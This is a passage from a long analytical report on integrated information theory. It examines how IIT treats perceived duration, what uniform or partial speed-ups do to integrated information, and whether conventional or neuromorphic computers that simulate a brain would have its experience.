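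A simpler way to fit a long event into a short state is to attach a label to it. Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016), in *Time Slices*, propose that the brain codes duration as a quantitative label, as it does other features. A percept of a 50-millisecond tone would not have to last 50 milliseconds, just as a percept of a long line doesn't have to be long. Comolatti and colleagues object that a label or a delay line represents time only to someone who already knows what time feels like. A photograph of footprints records the order of the steps only for a viewer who understands walking. They think the order must be part of the system's own causal structure. Someone who doubts that experience is identical to such a structure will find it no more explanatory than a label.

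### How short is an instant?

Comolatti and colleagues predict that the shortest interval people can resolve in experience will match the grain at which the complex has its highest φs. For neurons, they expect that grain to depend on how quickly synapses and cells can have their strongest effects.

Introspection is a poor guide to something this brief, so psychologists measure thresholds. They shorten the gap between two stimuli until people can no longer tell that one came first, or they speed up a flickering light until it looks steady. Comolatti and colleagues report results between 10 and 60 milliseconds, depending on the method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people need a gap of about 30 milliseconds to perceive two very brief stimuli as successive.

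These figures fit a grain of 30 milliseconds well, but White (2018), in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?*, shows that the full range is much wider. People can detect gaps in a sound of about 2 milliseconds, while some thresholds for judging order exceed 100. They vary even within one study that White cites:

| Stimuli | Threshold for judging their order |
|---|---|
| Tones of different pitch | 31 ms |
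| Identical visual stimuli in different places | 47 ms |
| Clicks, one to each ear | 58 ms |
| Different colours in the same place | 107 ms |

When White surveyed the published thresholds, he found no cluster around 30 milliseconds or any other value.

The thresholds also depend on the success rate researchers require. In a 1961 experiment, people put two stimuli in the right order 75% of the time when the gap was 20 milliseconds. White points out that requiring 90% accuracy would have given a threshold of 40 milliseconds.

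Another line of evidence for a 30-millisecond unit is that reaction times have seemed to cluster at regular intervals. White is sceptical of this too. When one critic sorted 1,200 essentially random values into 30-millisecond bins, strong peaks still appeared at about 45 and 90 milliseconds.

A threshold below 30 milliseconds doesn't refute IIT by itself, because people might do well at a task by using fast processes that they don't experience. But White argues that in several studies people actually perceived events less than 6 milliseconds apart as successive. A chain whose units each cover 30 milliseconds can't place those events in separate instants. IIT's formal definition allows some units of the complex to have a finer grain than others, but if the brain's units differed in this way, no single figure would describe its grain.

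The apparent match does not yet test the prediction, because Comolatti and colleagues chose 30 milliseconds as a figure compatible with the evidence on thresholds. To test it, someone would have to derive the grain from the neurons first and then measure the instants.

### How long is the extended present?

All else being equal, a chain with more units should give a longer extended present. Comolatti and colleagues predict that the present's length is proportional to the number of units. This table lists estimates of its actual length from their paper and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which differ by a factor of 40. The last column gives the chain length each estimate would require at 30 milliseconds per unit.

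| Who proposed it | Length of the extended present | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Strawson | 0.3 seconds | 10 |
| Benussi | 0.75 seconds | 25 |
| Lockwood | 1 to 1.5 seconds | 33 to 50 |
| Pöppel | 2 to 3 seconds | 67 to 100 |
| James | up to 12 seconds | 400 |

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Pöppel's figure rests on findings that people reproduce intervals accurately only up to 2 or 3 seconds, group metronome clicks into rhythms over about 2.5 seconds, and see ambiguous drawings switch appearance roughly every 3 seconds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that none of this directly concerns the immediate experience of change. It suggests a test in which you clap three times, about a second apart, and consider whether at the third clap you are still directly aware of the first or only remember it. Most people will probably say they only remember it, which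 favours the shorter estimates.

The 210 milliseconds in the illustration is shorter than even Strawson's figure, but Comolatti and colleagues picked it for convenience. They also expect the brain to have several levels of chains, with longer ones in higher areas. Something like this seems necessary, because people hear a syllable, a word and the rhythm of a sentence at the same time, and these differ greatly in length.

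### Does perception come in windows?

Some experiments suggest that the brain collects information over hundreds of milliseconds before anything becomes conscious. In *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019) showed people a vertical line followed by pairs of lines further and further from the centre, which looked like two streams moving apart. If the lower half of the first line was slightly offset to one side, the whole stream seemed to have the same offset, although the later lines were straight. If a later line was offset in the opposite direction, the two offsets cancelled out, and people couldn't report either one separately, even when they knew about both and tried.

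In one version, the first line had an offset, a line at 330 milliseconds had the opposite offset, and a line at 490 milliseconds had the same offset as the first. The offsets at 0 and 330 milliseconds fused, but people could report the one at 490 separately, even though it came only 160 milliseconds after the second. Closeness in time therefore didn't determine which offsets fused. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues conclude that integration happens within discrete windows lasting 290 to 450 milliseconds, depending on the person. When the first line was straight, people could report the offsets at 330 and 490 milliseconds separately, which suggests that the window opens when the stream begins and not at the first offset.

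More recently, Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 18 people who watched a shorter version of the stream. The recordings showed each offset about 200 milliseconds after it appeared, even when the person couldn't perceive it separately. A different pattern, about 400 to 600 milliseconds after the stream began, accompanied the fused percept. Menétrey and colleagues caution that this doesn't reveal the exact moment of experience, since the later pattern might reflect a decision about what to report.

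These findings suit IIT in one respect, because they suggest that a brief conscious state can contain the results of a much longer process. But the simple chain would not produce this grouping, because its trace slides forward with the input. If the trace covered 210 milliseconds, the offsets at 330 and 490 milliseconds would share an extended present for a while, and those at 0 and 330 never would, which is the reverse of how they fused. The chain would also keep two offsets separate and in order instead of averaging them. Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, argue more generally that sliding windows cannot explain apparent motion and related effects. Comolatti and colleagues allow later stimuli to change the trace of earlier ones through connections from higher areas. Either that happens here, or the offsets fuse before they reach the chain.

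White doubts that the windows belong to conscious perception as a whole. In a letter to *Inference* (2022), he points out that other tasks have different limits. People can combine the separately flashed letters of a word across 80 milliseconds, the corners of a square across 240, and two halves of a letter made of dots across 500. He thinks each process takes the time it needs and its result then enters consciousness separately.

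White also describes an older experiment in which a strobe light lit a line on a rotating disc. People saw several copies of the line at once, and the number of copies varied smoothly with the interval between flashes. If perception came in fixed frames, the number would have changed in steps. He accepts that frames of conscious perception remain possible, but thinks the evidence is against them.

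IIT doesn't need such frames, because the units of a complex can change state at different times, which makes the theory compatible with piecemeal updating. White's evidence is harder to reconcile with the claim that one time scale matters to the conscious subject, since he finds many time scales and no sign that any of them is special.

### Does every experience flow?

Comolatti and colleagues regard flow as a common property of experience, not an essential one. They credit Ishan Singhal and his colleagues with also recognising that flow needs a physical account. But Singhal's group thinks it is a mistake to treat flow as inessential, and that IIT needs a further axiom stating that every experience is extended in time, continuous and directed. They argue that the existing axioms already presuppose a "now", and that a now always has some extent.

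Part of their criticism was that IIT did not address order and direction within an experience. The directed chain does address them, but it doesn't settle whether time should be an axiom.

In IIT, time can't be an axiom because experiences without temporal content are conceivable. People also report having such experiences during deep meditation and under psychedelic drugs. Comolatti and colleagues call the meditative kind "pure presence".

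This answer faces a problem because people describe some of the same states as having no content or structure at all. IIT allows an experience with a single component but, as Barrett and colleagues note, not one with no components. If the reports are literally true, they count against the composition axiom as much as against a time axiom. If they are exaggerated, a "timeless" experience may still have lasted for a while and felt as if it did, even though nothing in it seemed to pass. IIT's proponents can drop the reports and rely on conceivability alone, but people disagree about what they can conceive.

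The dispute matters for comparing experiences by felt duration. If timeless experiences are possible, they have no felt duration, however long they last by the clock.

### Running the whole system faster

Comolatti and colleagues don't discuss what would happen if the entire system ran faster, but their account implies an answer. They define the duration of a moment as the number of instants it includes. Suppose that the chain, its delay line and everything around them run ten times faster:

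| | Original | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Update grain | 30 ms | 3 ms |
| Clock time that the trace covers | 210 ms | 21 ms |
| Instants in the extended present | 7 | 7 |

The units are in the same states and have the same transition probabilities, so the distinctions and relations are the same. If felt duration depends only on that structure, each experience feels as long as it did before. The same holds for any speed factor k. The clock time in the first two rows is divided by k, and the number of instants stays the same.

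The fast mind would notice a difference between itself and a world that had not sped up. At k = 1,000, its extended present would cover 0.21 milliseconds of outside events. A note lasting a quarter of a second would fill nearly 1,200 consecutive extended presents, so a tune at normal speed would no longer sound like a tune. If the mind were in a simulated environment that also ran a thousand times faster, the tune would sound the same as it did before the speed-up.

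People in emergencies sometimes report that the world slows down. One explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Lockwood, is that the extended present takes up less clock time but feels as long as usual, so fewer outside changes fit into it. A uniformly faster mind would be in that position all the time. Comolatti and colleagues suggest that strong emotion, meditation and drugs work differently, by altering the strength of the connections in the chain. That would change the structure and therefore the experience, whereas a uniform speed-up leaves the connection strengths unchanged.

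An extensional theorist could resist this conclusion. If a present that feels half a second long has to unfold over half a second of clock time, a faster system can't have the same felt duration as a slower one. But the theorist could instead treat the match between felt and clock time as just a fact about human brains at their usual speed, and accept that it changes with k.

Under this account, the answer is less certain for minds that differ in structure as well as speed. A chain of 14 units with a grain of 15 milliseconds also covers 210 milliseconds, but with twice as many instants. By the definition above, its extended present feels twice as long. One could equally say that it feels the same length and contains finer detail, and it is hard to see what would settle the matter. A pure change of speed avoids this problem because the two structures are identical, but they are identical only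 if the grain with the highest φs shrinks by the same factor as everything else.

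## What happens to integrated information when a system runs faster

If every part of a system speeds up by the same factor, IIT's formulas imply that the time grain shrinks by that factor too, and that φs and Φ stay the same. The derivation below is original to this report, but each step uses a published definition.

### The uniform case

Take a set of micro units and call their transition probability matrix P. Each tick lasts δ seconds. A candidate for the complex is a choice of macro units, each with an update grain of τ ticks and its own mapping. IIT's procedure calculates the candidate's φs from these, P and the current state:

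φs = f(P, τ, mapping, current state)

The length of a tick, δ, doesn't appear, because τ is a number of ticks, not seconds. Marshall and colleagues even avoid describing macro units as groupings "over time", on the grounds that IIT does not require spacetime to be fundamental.

Now suppose that a second set of units has the same matrix P, but each of its ticks lasts δ/k seconds. Every candidate in the slow system has a counterpart in the fast one with the same φs. The same candidate therefore wins in both, and its macro states take the same number of ticks. In clock time, the winning grains are:

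slow system: T = τ × δ

fast system: τ × δ/k = T/k

Φ depends only on the winner's matrix and its current state, so each state also has the same Φ as before. If the slow system passes through three states with Φ values of 90, 100 and 110, then at k = 1,000 the fast system passes through the same states, with the same values, in a thousandth of the time. A grain of 30 milliseconds becomes 30 microseconds. If the units of the complex have different grains, each grain shrinks by the same factor.

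Running the system k times faster multiplies the number of bits it processes per second by k, but it does not change φs or Φ, because they are not rates.

Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) contains a physical version of the same reasoning, although it isn't about fast systems. Suppose someone stimulates one half of a brain in many different ways and looks for effects on the other half. After a tenth of a millisecond there are none, so Φ is zero. After about 100 milliseconds the effects have appeared and Φ has grown. Waiting much longer doesn't increase it further, because the brain settles into states that depend less and less on the stimulation. Tononi attributes this time course to the delays along nerve fibres and the duration of currents at synapses. If all of these were a thousand times shorter, Φ would grow as much in a tenth of a millisecond as it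 does in the brain in 100 milliseconds.

The same paper claims that experience flows at a characteristic speed and "cannot be much faster or much slower". Tononi's example is that nobody can speed up their experience to follow a film played a hundred times too fast. That is true of people, whose neural delays are fixed, but it gives no reason to think that a system with shorter delays would be limited to the human speed.

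A different theory supports a similar conclusion. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, two systems that have the same intrinsic structure at a given grain also share the properties that matter for consciousness. That result takes the grain as given, whereas in the derivation above the grain follows from the matrix.

The derivation is more or less trivial, since IIT describes a system by its matrix and the matrix leaves out speed. But it has a surprising consequence. If the micro matrix is the physical universe, as Marshall and colleagues hold, a universe in which everything ran a thousand times faster would be the same universe. A system can be fast only relative to something else, such as its surroundings or the particles it consists of. Any real speed-up therefore leaves something running at the old speed, which might change the result.

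The theory's problems also apply to the derivation. If φs has no definite value at some grain because the system has memory, as Barrett and colleagues argue is true of brains, it also has no definite value at the matching grain of the fast system.

### When only some parts speed up

If the units of a system speed up but the connections between them don't, signals that used to arrive in time may arrive too late, which changes the transition probabilities.

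The two-unit system from the first section can show the effect. A copies B correctly nine times out of ten, and B copies A correctly seven times out of ten. Suppose B makes mistakes for two reasons. In 80% of updates, the signal from A arrives in time, and B copies it correctly three times out of four. In the other 20%, the signal arrives too late to affect B, which turns on or off at random. The probability that B copies A correctly is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70, as before.

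Now the units run faster while the connection from A to B keeps its old speed, so that the signal arrives in time in only 40% of updates. B copies A correctly with a probability of 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60. The connection from A to B is still the weakest point, so

φs = 0.9 × 0.60 × log₂(0.60 / 0.50) ≈ 0.14.

Alternatively, the connection could speed up while the units don't, so that the signal always arrives in time. The table compares these cases, with Φ calculated as in the first section.

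| What speeds up | Signal from A arrives in time | B copies A correctly | φs | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or everything equally | 80% | 0.70 | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Only the units | 40% | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Only the connection from A to B | 100% | 0.75 | 0.39 | 1.75 |

Φ falls by more than half if only the units speed up and rises by nearly 30% if only the connection does. The pair remains the complex throughout, because neither unit has any φs alone. In a larger system, a connection that stays slow while the units speed up could become the system's weakest point, and the complex could shrink or split.

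A single unreliable unit can greatly reduce a system's intrinsic information, which measures how strongly the system's state picks out a particular cause and effect before the system is cut into parts. In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall and colleagues consider four perfectly reliable units with an intrinsic information of 4 ibits. When they make one unit noisy, so that it goes to its expected state only 60% of the time, the intrinsic information drops to 1.95 ibits.

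The 2025 revision of φs reverses the direction of this change. Under the revision, the four reliable units have an intrinsic information of zero. With the noisy unit, it rises to about 0.74, because the new ceiling is −log₂(0.6). IIT therefore doesn't imply that a lagging part always reduces consciousness. The effect depends on how noisy the system was to begin with and on the version of the formula.

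### When the smallest tick stays the same

The derivation shortened the ticks along with everything else. But if nature has a smallest time step, it is presumably the same for fast and slow systems. Comolatti and colleagues use a tick of about one picosecond (a trillionth of a second) for illustration. A macro state of 30 milliseconds then takes 30 billion ticks, and one of 30 microseconds takes 30 million. More has to happen in each tick of the fast system, so its micro matrix can't be the same as the slow system's.

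A single unit shows when this matters. Mayner and colleagues analyse a unit that keeps its present state with probability p and otherwise switches. Under the revised theory, its φs is the smaller of p × log₂(2p) and −log₂(p). The first is low when the unit behaves almost randomly, the second when it is almost perfectly predictable. φs peaks at 0.427, when p = 0.744.

Suppose that a tick lasts one millisecond and that the unit keeps its state with a probability of 0.988 per tick. Over longer steps, it has more chances to switch, and the probability of finding it in its original state falls towards one half. If one reads the unit's state at the last tick of each step, the results are:

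| Length of step | Chance that the unit is in the same state | φs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.988 | 0.02 |
| 10 ms | 0.892 | 0.16 |
| 30 ms | 0.741 | 0.42 |
| 100 ms | 0.544 | 0.07 |

The best step is 30 milliseconds. (Before the 2025 revision, a lone unit never gained from a longer step. This one does, because over a single tick it is too predictable.)

If the unit runs ten times faster (k = 10) but ticks still last a millisecond, each tick brings as much change as ten did before. The best step is then three ticks. At k = 30, it is one tick. In both cases φs is still 0.42. At k = 100, the best step would be 0.3 milliseconds, but a step can't be shorter than one tick, so the unit is limited to a one-tick step and its φs falls to 0.07.

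For this unit, then, a fixed tick makes almost no difference until the best step is only a few ticks long. With picosecond ticks and an original grain of 30 milliseconds, that would happen only at speed factors in the billions. At k = 1,000, rounding the best step to a whole number of ticks would change φs by less than a hundred-millionth of an ibit.

When a system has many overlapping candidates, it is harder to predict which will have the highest φs after a change of speed, because the other candidates' φs can change too. At a grain of one tick, the unit's φs was 0.02 at its original speed and 0.16 when it ran ten times faster. The φs of a fine-grained candidate can therefore rise while that of the original winner stays the same, and it might overtake the winner. The fast system also has fewer candidates, because a window of 30 million ticks allows far fewer mappings than one of 30 billion.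 The slow system's best candidate could therefore have no counterpart in the fast system. Nobody can search either set of candidates, so nobody can say how often the winner would change.

The same difficulty arises without a smallest tick. Brains and electronic circuits consist of the same kinds of particles, which follow the same laws at the same pace however fast the whole system runs. A fast copy of a brain might reproduce the transition probabilities among the brain's neurons and still differ from it at the level of atoms. Because IIT compares candidates at every level, a match at the level of neurons doesn't guarantee that this level has the highest Φ in both systems. If it does, each state has the same Φ in both. If the atomic level has the highest Φ in one of them, the derivation doesn't apply.

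### When the surroundings stay slow

A system can also speed up while its surroundings don't. The quarter-second note from the previous section lasts for about eight macro states of the slow system, but more than 8,000 of the fast one. The fast system receives the same input again and again, and may settle into states that the slow one didn't have time to reach before the next note arrived.

Speeding up a system but not its input doesn't change the Φ of any given state, as long as the transition probability matrix stays the same. It changes which states occur, and because Φ varies from state to state, the fast system's mean Φ could be higher or lower than the slow one's. Someone who found a difference between the two means might wrongly conclude that speed itself had altered the amount of consciousness. Testing the effect of speed alone would require speeding up the input by the same factor.

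Slow surroundings can affect the matrix as well. When IIT calculates effects over a single tick, it holds the units outside the system fixed, but those units can change over the many ticks that a macro state covers. Mayner and colleagues list such changes among the sources of indeterminism at coarse grains. For a system with a grain of 30 microseconds, ordinary surroundings hardly change during one macro state, so this source of indeterminism nearly disappears. φs would then rise if the outside changes had only added harmful noise, or fall if they had kept the system from becoming too predictable.

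### Does the best grain have the most integrated information, or the fastest integration?

So far, the best grain has been the one with the highest φs. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026) studies the mathematical links between IIT and a theory of self-organization. It defines the right unit of subjective time differently, as the one that "maximises rate of information integration". Taken literally, this means dividing the integrated information by the length of the time step before comparing grains.

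The two rules can give different answers, as these invented numbers show:

| Time step | φs | φs per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 30 ms | 0.5 | 0.017 |
| 100 ms | 0.6 | 0.006 |

φs is highest with a step of 100 milliseconds, but φs per second is highest with a step of 10 milliseconds. The 100-millisecond step has three times the φs of the 10-millisecond step but lasts ten times as long.

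Kearney cites the third version of IIT, which *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) sets out in full. Its exclusion axiom mentions speed, as Tononi's 2015 wording did, but the corresponding postulate defines a complex as a local maximum of integrated information over elements, space and time. Finding that maximum involves varying the time step, among other things, but the definition does not divide integrated information by the length of the step.

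In the fourth version, Albantakis and colleagues keep the same rule but replace the older quantity with φs, and they don't divide by time either. Kearney's "rate" isn't what IIT's proponents have written, but it may just be a loose choice of word, since Kearney also selects the conscious system by its maximum Φ without dividing by time.

The rate rule could still be a good rule, even if it isn't IIT's. Kearney motivates it with differences between species. People can follow a flickering light up to about 60 flashes per second and the blowfly *Lucilia sericata* up to about 180, so the appropriate time step for vision should differ between them. That seems plausible, but it doesn't favour the rate rule over IIT's, because if the fly's visual system reacts three times as fast, the step with the highest φs should be shorter too.

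The rate rule has a problem: it can make the smallest tick the grain. In the single-unit example, φs per millisecond is about 0.017 at a step of one millisecond and 0.014 at a step of 30, so the rule selects one tick. If physicists discovered that ticks were half as long, the selected grain would halve, although the unit behaved just as before. Not all systems with signal delays have this problem. In the earlier relay example, the pair had no integrated information after one update and a φs of 0.48 after two, so the rate was also higher over two updates.

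The principle of maximal existence gives IIT a reason to reject the rate rule, because a candidate with a low φs and a very short time step would exist only slightly, however quickly it updated. Defenders of IIT could also object that dividing by seconds brings in an outside clock, whereas φs is supposed to measure what a system is for itself, but this objection is weaker because one could divide by the number of ticks instead.

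The choice between the rules matters most when fast and slow parts belong to overlapping candidates. Suppose a large system has a φs of 0.6 at 100 milliseconds, and a small circuit within it has a φs of 0.01 at a hundredth of a millisecond. IIT's rule selects the large system. The rate rule selects the circuit, which has 1 ibit per millisecond against the large system's 0.006, so the large system isn't conscious as a whole. Under the rate rule, a person with a fast implant that had become part of the relevant network might lose their ordinary consciousness because a tiny system inside that network was conscious instead. This result is strange, and nothing in IIT's axioms seems to support it.

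The two rules agree that a uniform speed-up leaves the amount of consciousness in each state unchanged. Speeding everything up by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the rate at every grain by 1,000, so the grains keep the same ranking. In the invented example, the rate rule now chooses a grain of 10 microseconds instead of 10 milliseconds, and the states at that grain keep the same φs and the same Φ. The rate rises from 0.02 to 20 ibits per millisecond, but IIT measures the amount of consciousness by Φ. Measuring it by the rate would be a separate proposal from using the rate to choose a grain, and would imply that the faster system has 1,000 times more consciousness at every moment.

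## Whether digital hardware has the integrated information to speed up

The argument that speed leaves Φ unchanged applies to two systems with the same transition probability matrix. A brain and a computer that simulates it have different matrices, because the computer is made of transistors that are connected very differently. How much experience a simulated mind has per second therefore depends first on whether the computer has that mind's integrated information. IIT's proponents think that an ordinary computer doesn't, at any speed.

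### The machine and the program

Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, so a copy of a mind that preserves the algorithm also preserves the consciousness. According to IIT, the copy has to preserve the cause-effect structure. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that these requirements differ because many causal structures can carry out the same algorithm, which leaves out much of how a machine's parts affect one another. IIT's proponents think consciousness depends on some of what the algorithm leaves out.

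Their reason comes from the postulate that existing means having cause-effect power. An engineer can put a memory cell into any state and record what follows, but can change a simulated neuron only by changing the memory cells that encode it. The causal power therefore belongs to the cells and their wiring. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) treats the simulation as virtual, with no causal structure of its own. *Consciousness* (2014) compares it to a simulated giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer.

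The comparison with the star doesn't prove much. As *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* points out, calling something a simulation doesn't establish that it lacks what consciousness depends on. A simulated star has no gravity, but a simulated pocket calculator does add. The dispute is over whether consciousness is more like gravity or more like addition. IIT's proponents also have a calculation, which is a better argument.

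### A four-unit network and the computer that simulates it

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a small network with a model computer that simulates it. The network, called the target, has four on-off units, P, Q, R and S. The computer has 117 units, arranged like an ordinary stored-program machine. Four data registers, one for each unit of the target, hold the present state of the simulation. Other registers hold the program, which is the target's transition probability matrix stored as data. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among many inputs, combines the present state with the program to find the next state. Buffers hold the result until a clock signal moves it into the data registers.

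The computer takes eight updates to simulate one step of the target, and its data registers don't change in the meantime. Apart from this delay, the registers indefinitely go through the same sequence of states as the target.

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, summarise what the analysis found when each unit and each update counted separately:

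| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 4 | 117 |
| φs of the whole system | above zero | 0 |
| Number of complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ of each complex | high for its size | 6 or less |

The 24 values would add up to at most 144 ibits, but no subject would have that amount of experience, since each complex is separate.

The computer as a whole has a φs of zero because its clock controls the rest of the machine and, in a simple design, receives nothing back. φs depends on the cut that makes the least difference, and cutting the connections into the clock makes none. Even without the clock, the remaining units can influence one another only through a few central pathways, which Marshall and colleagues call bottlenecks, so the rest of the machine also breaks up into smaller systems. According to *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022), the parts with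 a φs above zero include the clock and the memory registers.

Findlay and colleagues then reprogrammed the same computer to simulate a different four-unit network, which follows Rule 110. The new network had a very different cause-effect structure from the old one, but the computer's complexes stayed small and simple. This makes sense because loading a program changes the states of some memory units but not the connections between units.

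IIT's proponents have become more confident since *Consciousness*, which said only that "we suspect" a computer would break down into many small complexes. Tononi and Boly now write that IIT's postulates can prove that present-day computers lack our experience. But the calculation covers 117 units. Extending the conclusion to a processor with billions of transistors relies on the similarity of the designs, not on a measurement of any real machine. The inference is reasonable, since real processors also have clocks and shared pathways.

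The 2025 revision of φs gives zero for both the target and the computer, because both models consist of Boolean units without noise. The contrast between one rich complex and 24 poor ones therefore exists only under the older formula. Marshall and colleagues propose adding noise to the systems they compare in future. This should make the target's φs positive again, but it wouldn't raise the φs of the computer as a whole, because noise doesn't create a connection back to the clock.

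### Could eight updates count as one?

So far the analysis has used the computer's finest units and updates. IIT also requires a search of coarser grains, and one of them looks very promising here. If an experimenter ignores everything except the four data registers, sets them to each of their 16 possible states at the start of a simulated step, and reads them again eight updates later, the resulting table is the target's transition probability matrix. A φs calculated directly from that table would equal the target's φs, and the simulated system's time step would reappear in the hardware as a grain of eight updates.

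Marshall and colleagues deny that this happens. They write that the computer still fails to reproduce the target's structure at coarser grains, because of the bottlenecks and because its intrinsic units don't correspond to the functions it performs. They give no φs values for coarser grains and refer to an earlier version of *Intrinsic units* for the details. The main text of the published version sets out the rules for macro units and applies them to three small systems, none of them a computer. There are far too many mappings to settle the matter by checking each one.

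The rules give a reason to think they are right. Under the procedure in *Intrinsic units*, a micro unit can belong to only one macro unit. A background unit can pass on the effects of only one macro unit, and the procedure replaces its inputs from other macro units with noise. Suppose a machine simulates two units, A and B, that affect each other. It has a register for each unit and one shared circuit, M, which works out A's next state and then B's. All influence between the registers goes through M.

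| Where M belongs | Influence that remains | φs of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Inside A's macro unit | Only B on A | 0 |
| Inside B's macro unit | Only A on B | 0 |
| Background assigned to A | Only A on B | 0 |
| Background assigned to B | Only B on A | 0 |

In every row, influence runs only one way, so there is a cut that changes nothing. A longer time step doesn't change this. M could also count as a third unit, but the system would then have a different structure from the simulated pair. If each register had its own circuit instead, that circuit could be part of the register's macro unit, and influence could run both ways.

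The 117-unit computer uses one multiplexer for all four simulated units. To the extent that the same gates serve more than one simulated unit, the same reasoning rules out the promising grain. The experimenter's table correctly describes the machine's behaviour, but IIT doesn't calculate φs from it.

Marshall and colleagues justify the rule by saying that a micro unit's causal power should be counted only once. A critic might object that M works on A at one moment and on B at another, so it isn't obvious that counting both jobs counts anything twice. IIT's conclusion about ordinary computers therefore depends partly on a technical rule about sharing, as well as on the broad idea that consciousness requires integration. If a later version of the theory allowed a circuit to serve different macro units at different times, the analysis at coarser grains would have to be redone.

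### Which of the machine's time steps matters

A computer running a brain simulation has several time steps, and they can differ by factors of thousands. Here is an invented example of a processor with a clock rate of three billion cycles per second:

| Time step | Clock time |
|---|---|
| One transistor switches | 0.01 nanoseconds |
| One processor cycle | 0.33 nanoseconds |
| One simulated step, representing 1 millisecond in the brain | 1,000 nanoseconds |

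The simulation runs a thousand times faster than the brain, so k = 1,000. If the brain's grain is 30 milliseconds, a functionalist might expect the simulated mind to have a grain of 30 simulated steps, or 30 microseconds of clock time.

According to IIT, the step that matters for each physical complex is the one at which its φs is highest. *Consciousness* suggested that a computer's small complexes would exist at the very fast time scale of its clock. The finer step at which individual transistors switch could matter instead, if some set of them had a higher φs at that step. The simulated step would matter only if the hardware contained macro units that updated at that step, which the bottlenecks and the shared circuits seem to prevent.

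If engineers double the clock rate, everything in the processor happens twice as fast and k rises to 2,000. The simulated mind doesn't gain any experience, because under IIT it had none. The processor's own small complexes pass through their states twice as quickly, each state with the same Φ as before. A programmer could instead raise k to 2,000 by finding a method that needs half as many cycles per simulated step, without making the circuits any faster. For a functionalist, both changes speed up the same mind, but under IIT only the faster clock speeds up anything that could have an experience, and those experiences have nothing to do with the simulated brain.

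IIT doesn't strictly imply that a computer contains no experience. The theory defines a complex as a substrate of consciousness and sets no minimum Φ, so it is hard to see how even a small complex could have exactly zero experience. Tononi and Boly nevertheless describe small complexes outside the brain's main one as "ontological dust" that isn't conscious in any meaningful way.

The 2025 revision makes even this residue doubtful in very reliable electronics. Suppose a set has a billion switches, and each makes an error once in 10¹⁵ updates. The chance that they all update correctly at the next step is so close to one that the new ceiling limits the set's φs to about 0.0000014 ibits, about 1/200,000 of the φs of the noisy two-unit system in the first section. If the chip ran faster than it was designed to and made a thousand times more errors, the ceiling would rise to 0.0014 ibits. Higher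 speed could therefore increase φs in this case, but only by making the chip less reliable.

### Hardware with a brain's organization

IIT doesn't restrict consciousness to living tissue. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if it satisfied the postulates and had a causal structure very similar to ours. The best candidates today are neuromorphic computers, in which many artificial neurons work in parallel and send signals directly to one another. Tononi and colleagues exclude neuromorphic and quantum computers from their conclusion about computers.

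The question about speed arises for such hardware because each artificial neuron has its own physical reaction time. If every reaction time and delay were a thousand times shorter than in the brain, and the transition probabilities were the same at every grain that matters, the result for a uniform speed-up would apply. BrainScaleS, a neuromorphic platform that Marshall and colleagues suggest using for tests, has analogue neurons that run about a thousand times faster than biological ones.

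A neuromorphic chip doesn't necessarily have the right structure, however. Many of these chips save wiring by sending signals from many neurons along the same lines in turn, which brings back the shared circuit. Each artificial neuron would also have to be more integrated than its parts to qualify as a unit. An ordinary microprocessor programmed to behave like a neuron would probably fail this condition, for the same reasons that the 117-unit computer is not a complex. A brain made of 86 billion tiny conventional computers, one per neuron, might therefore have no more experience than one large computer. Finally, the chip would need the right amount of noise.

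Marshall and colleagues plan to model a neuromorphic computer and calculate its complexes while it simulates a known target. They say the hardware might have hardly any structure, a rich structure unrelated to the target, or a rich structure that matches it. Only a match would support the idea that a fast copy has the original's experiences. The calculation will be harder than the one for the conventional computer, because the neuromorphic computer is densely connected and lacks the bottlenecks that allow shortcuts.

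### Replacing neurons one at a time

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan criticises IIT's rejection of functionalism in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), using variations on a well-known thought experiment. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with electronic devices that respond to every input as the original neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, and they keep saying that they feel fine and that the coffee smells as good as ever. If the final brain is unconscious, their experience must have faded or vanished without their being able to say so.

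IIT's proponents can accept that the complex and the experience both survive if each device has the right internal structure and its own connections to the others. They need to disagree only about a further step, in which the surgeons transfer the work of all the devices to one central processor. After that, the person still says the same things, but according to IIT the single complex has broken up.

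That further step is awkward for a theory that starts from the certainty of one's own experience. After the transfer, the system would insist that its experience is immediate and undeniable, and it would produce those words by simulating the same steps as before. This raises the question of what entitles anyone else to be certain of their own experience. Shanahan sees a tension here in IIT's treatment of self-knowledge but does not conclude that functionalism is true.

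A reply could be built from *Only what exists can cause*. Tononi and colleagues argue there that a conscious person's decisions and actions are caused by the experience itself, whereas a computer's outputs are caused by many separate transistors, "dust causing dust". If so, the person's report of an experience would have a different kind of cause from the computer's identical report. This distinguishes the two cases only for someone who already accepts IIT's account of causation. That account rests on the same postulates, so a functionalist has no independent reason to accept it.

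### The unfolding argument

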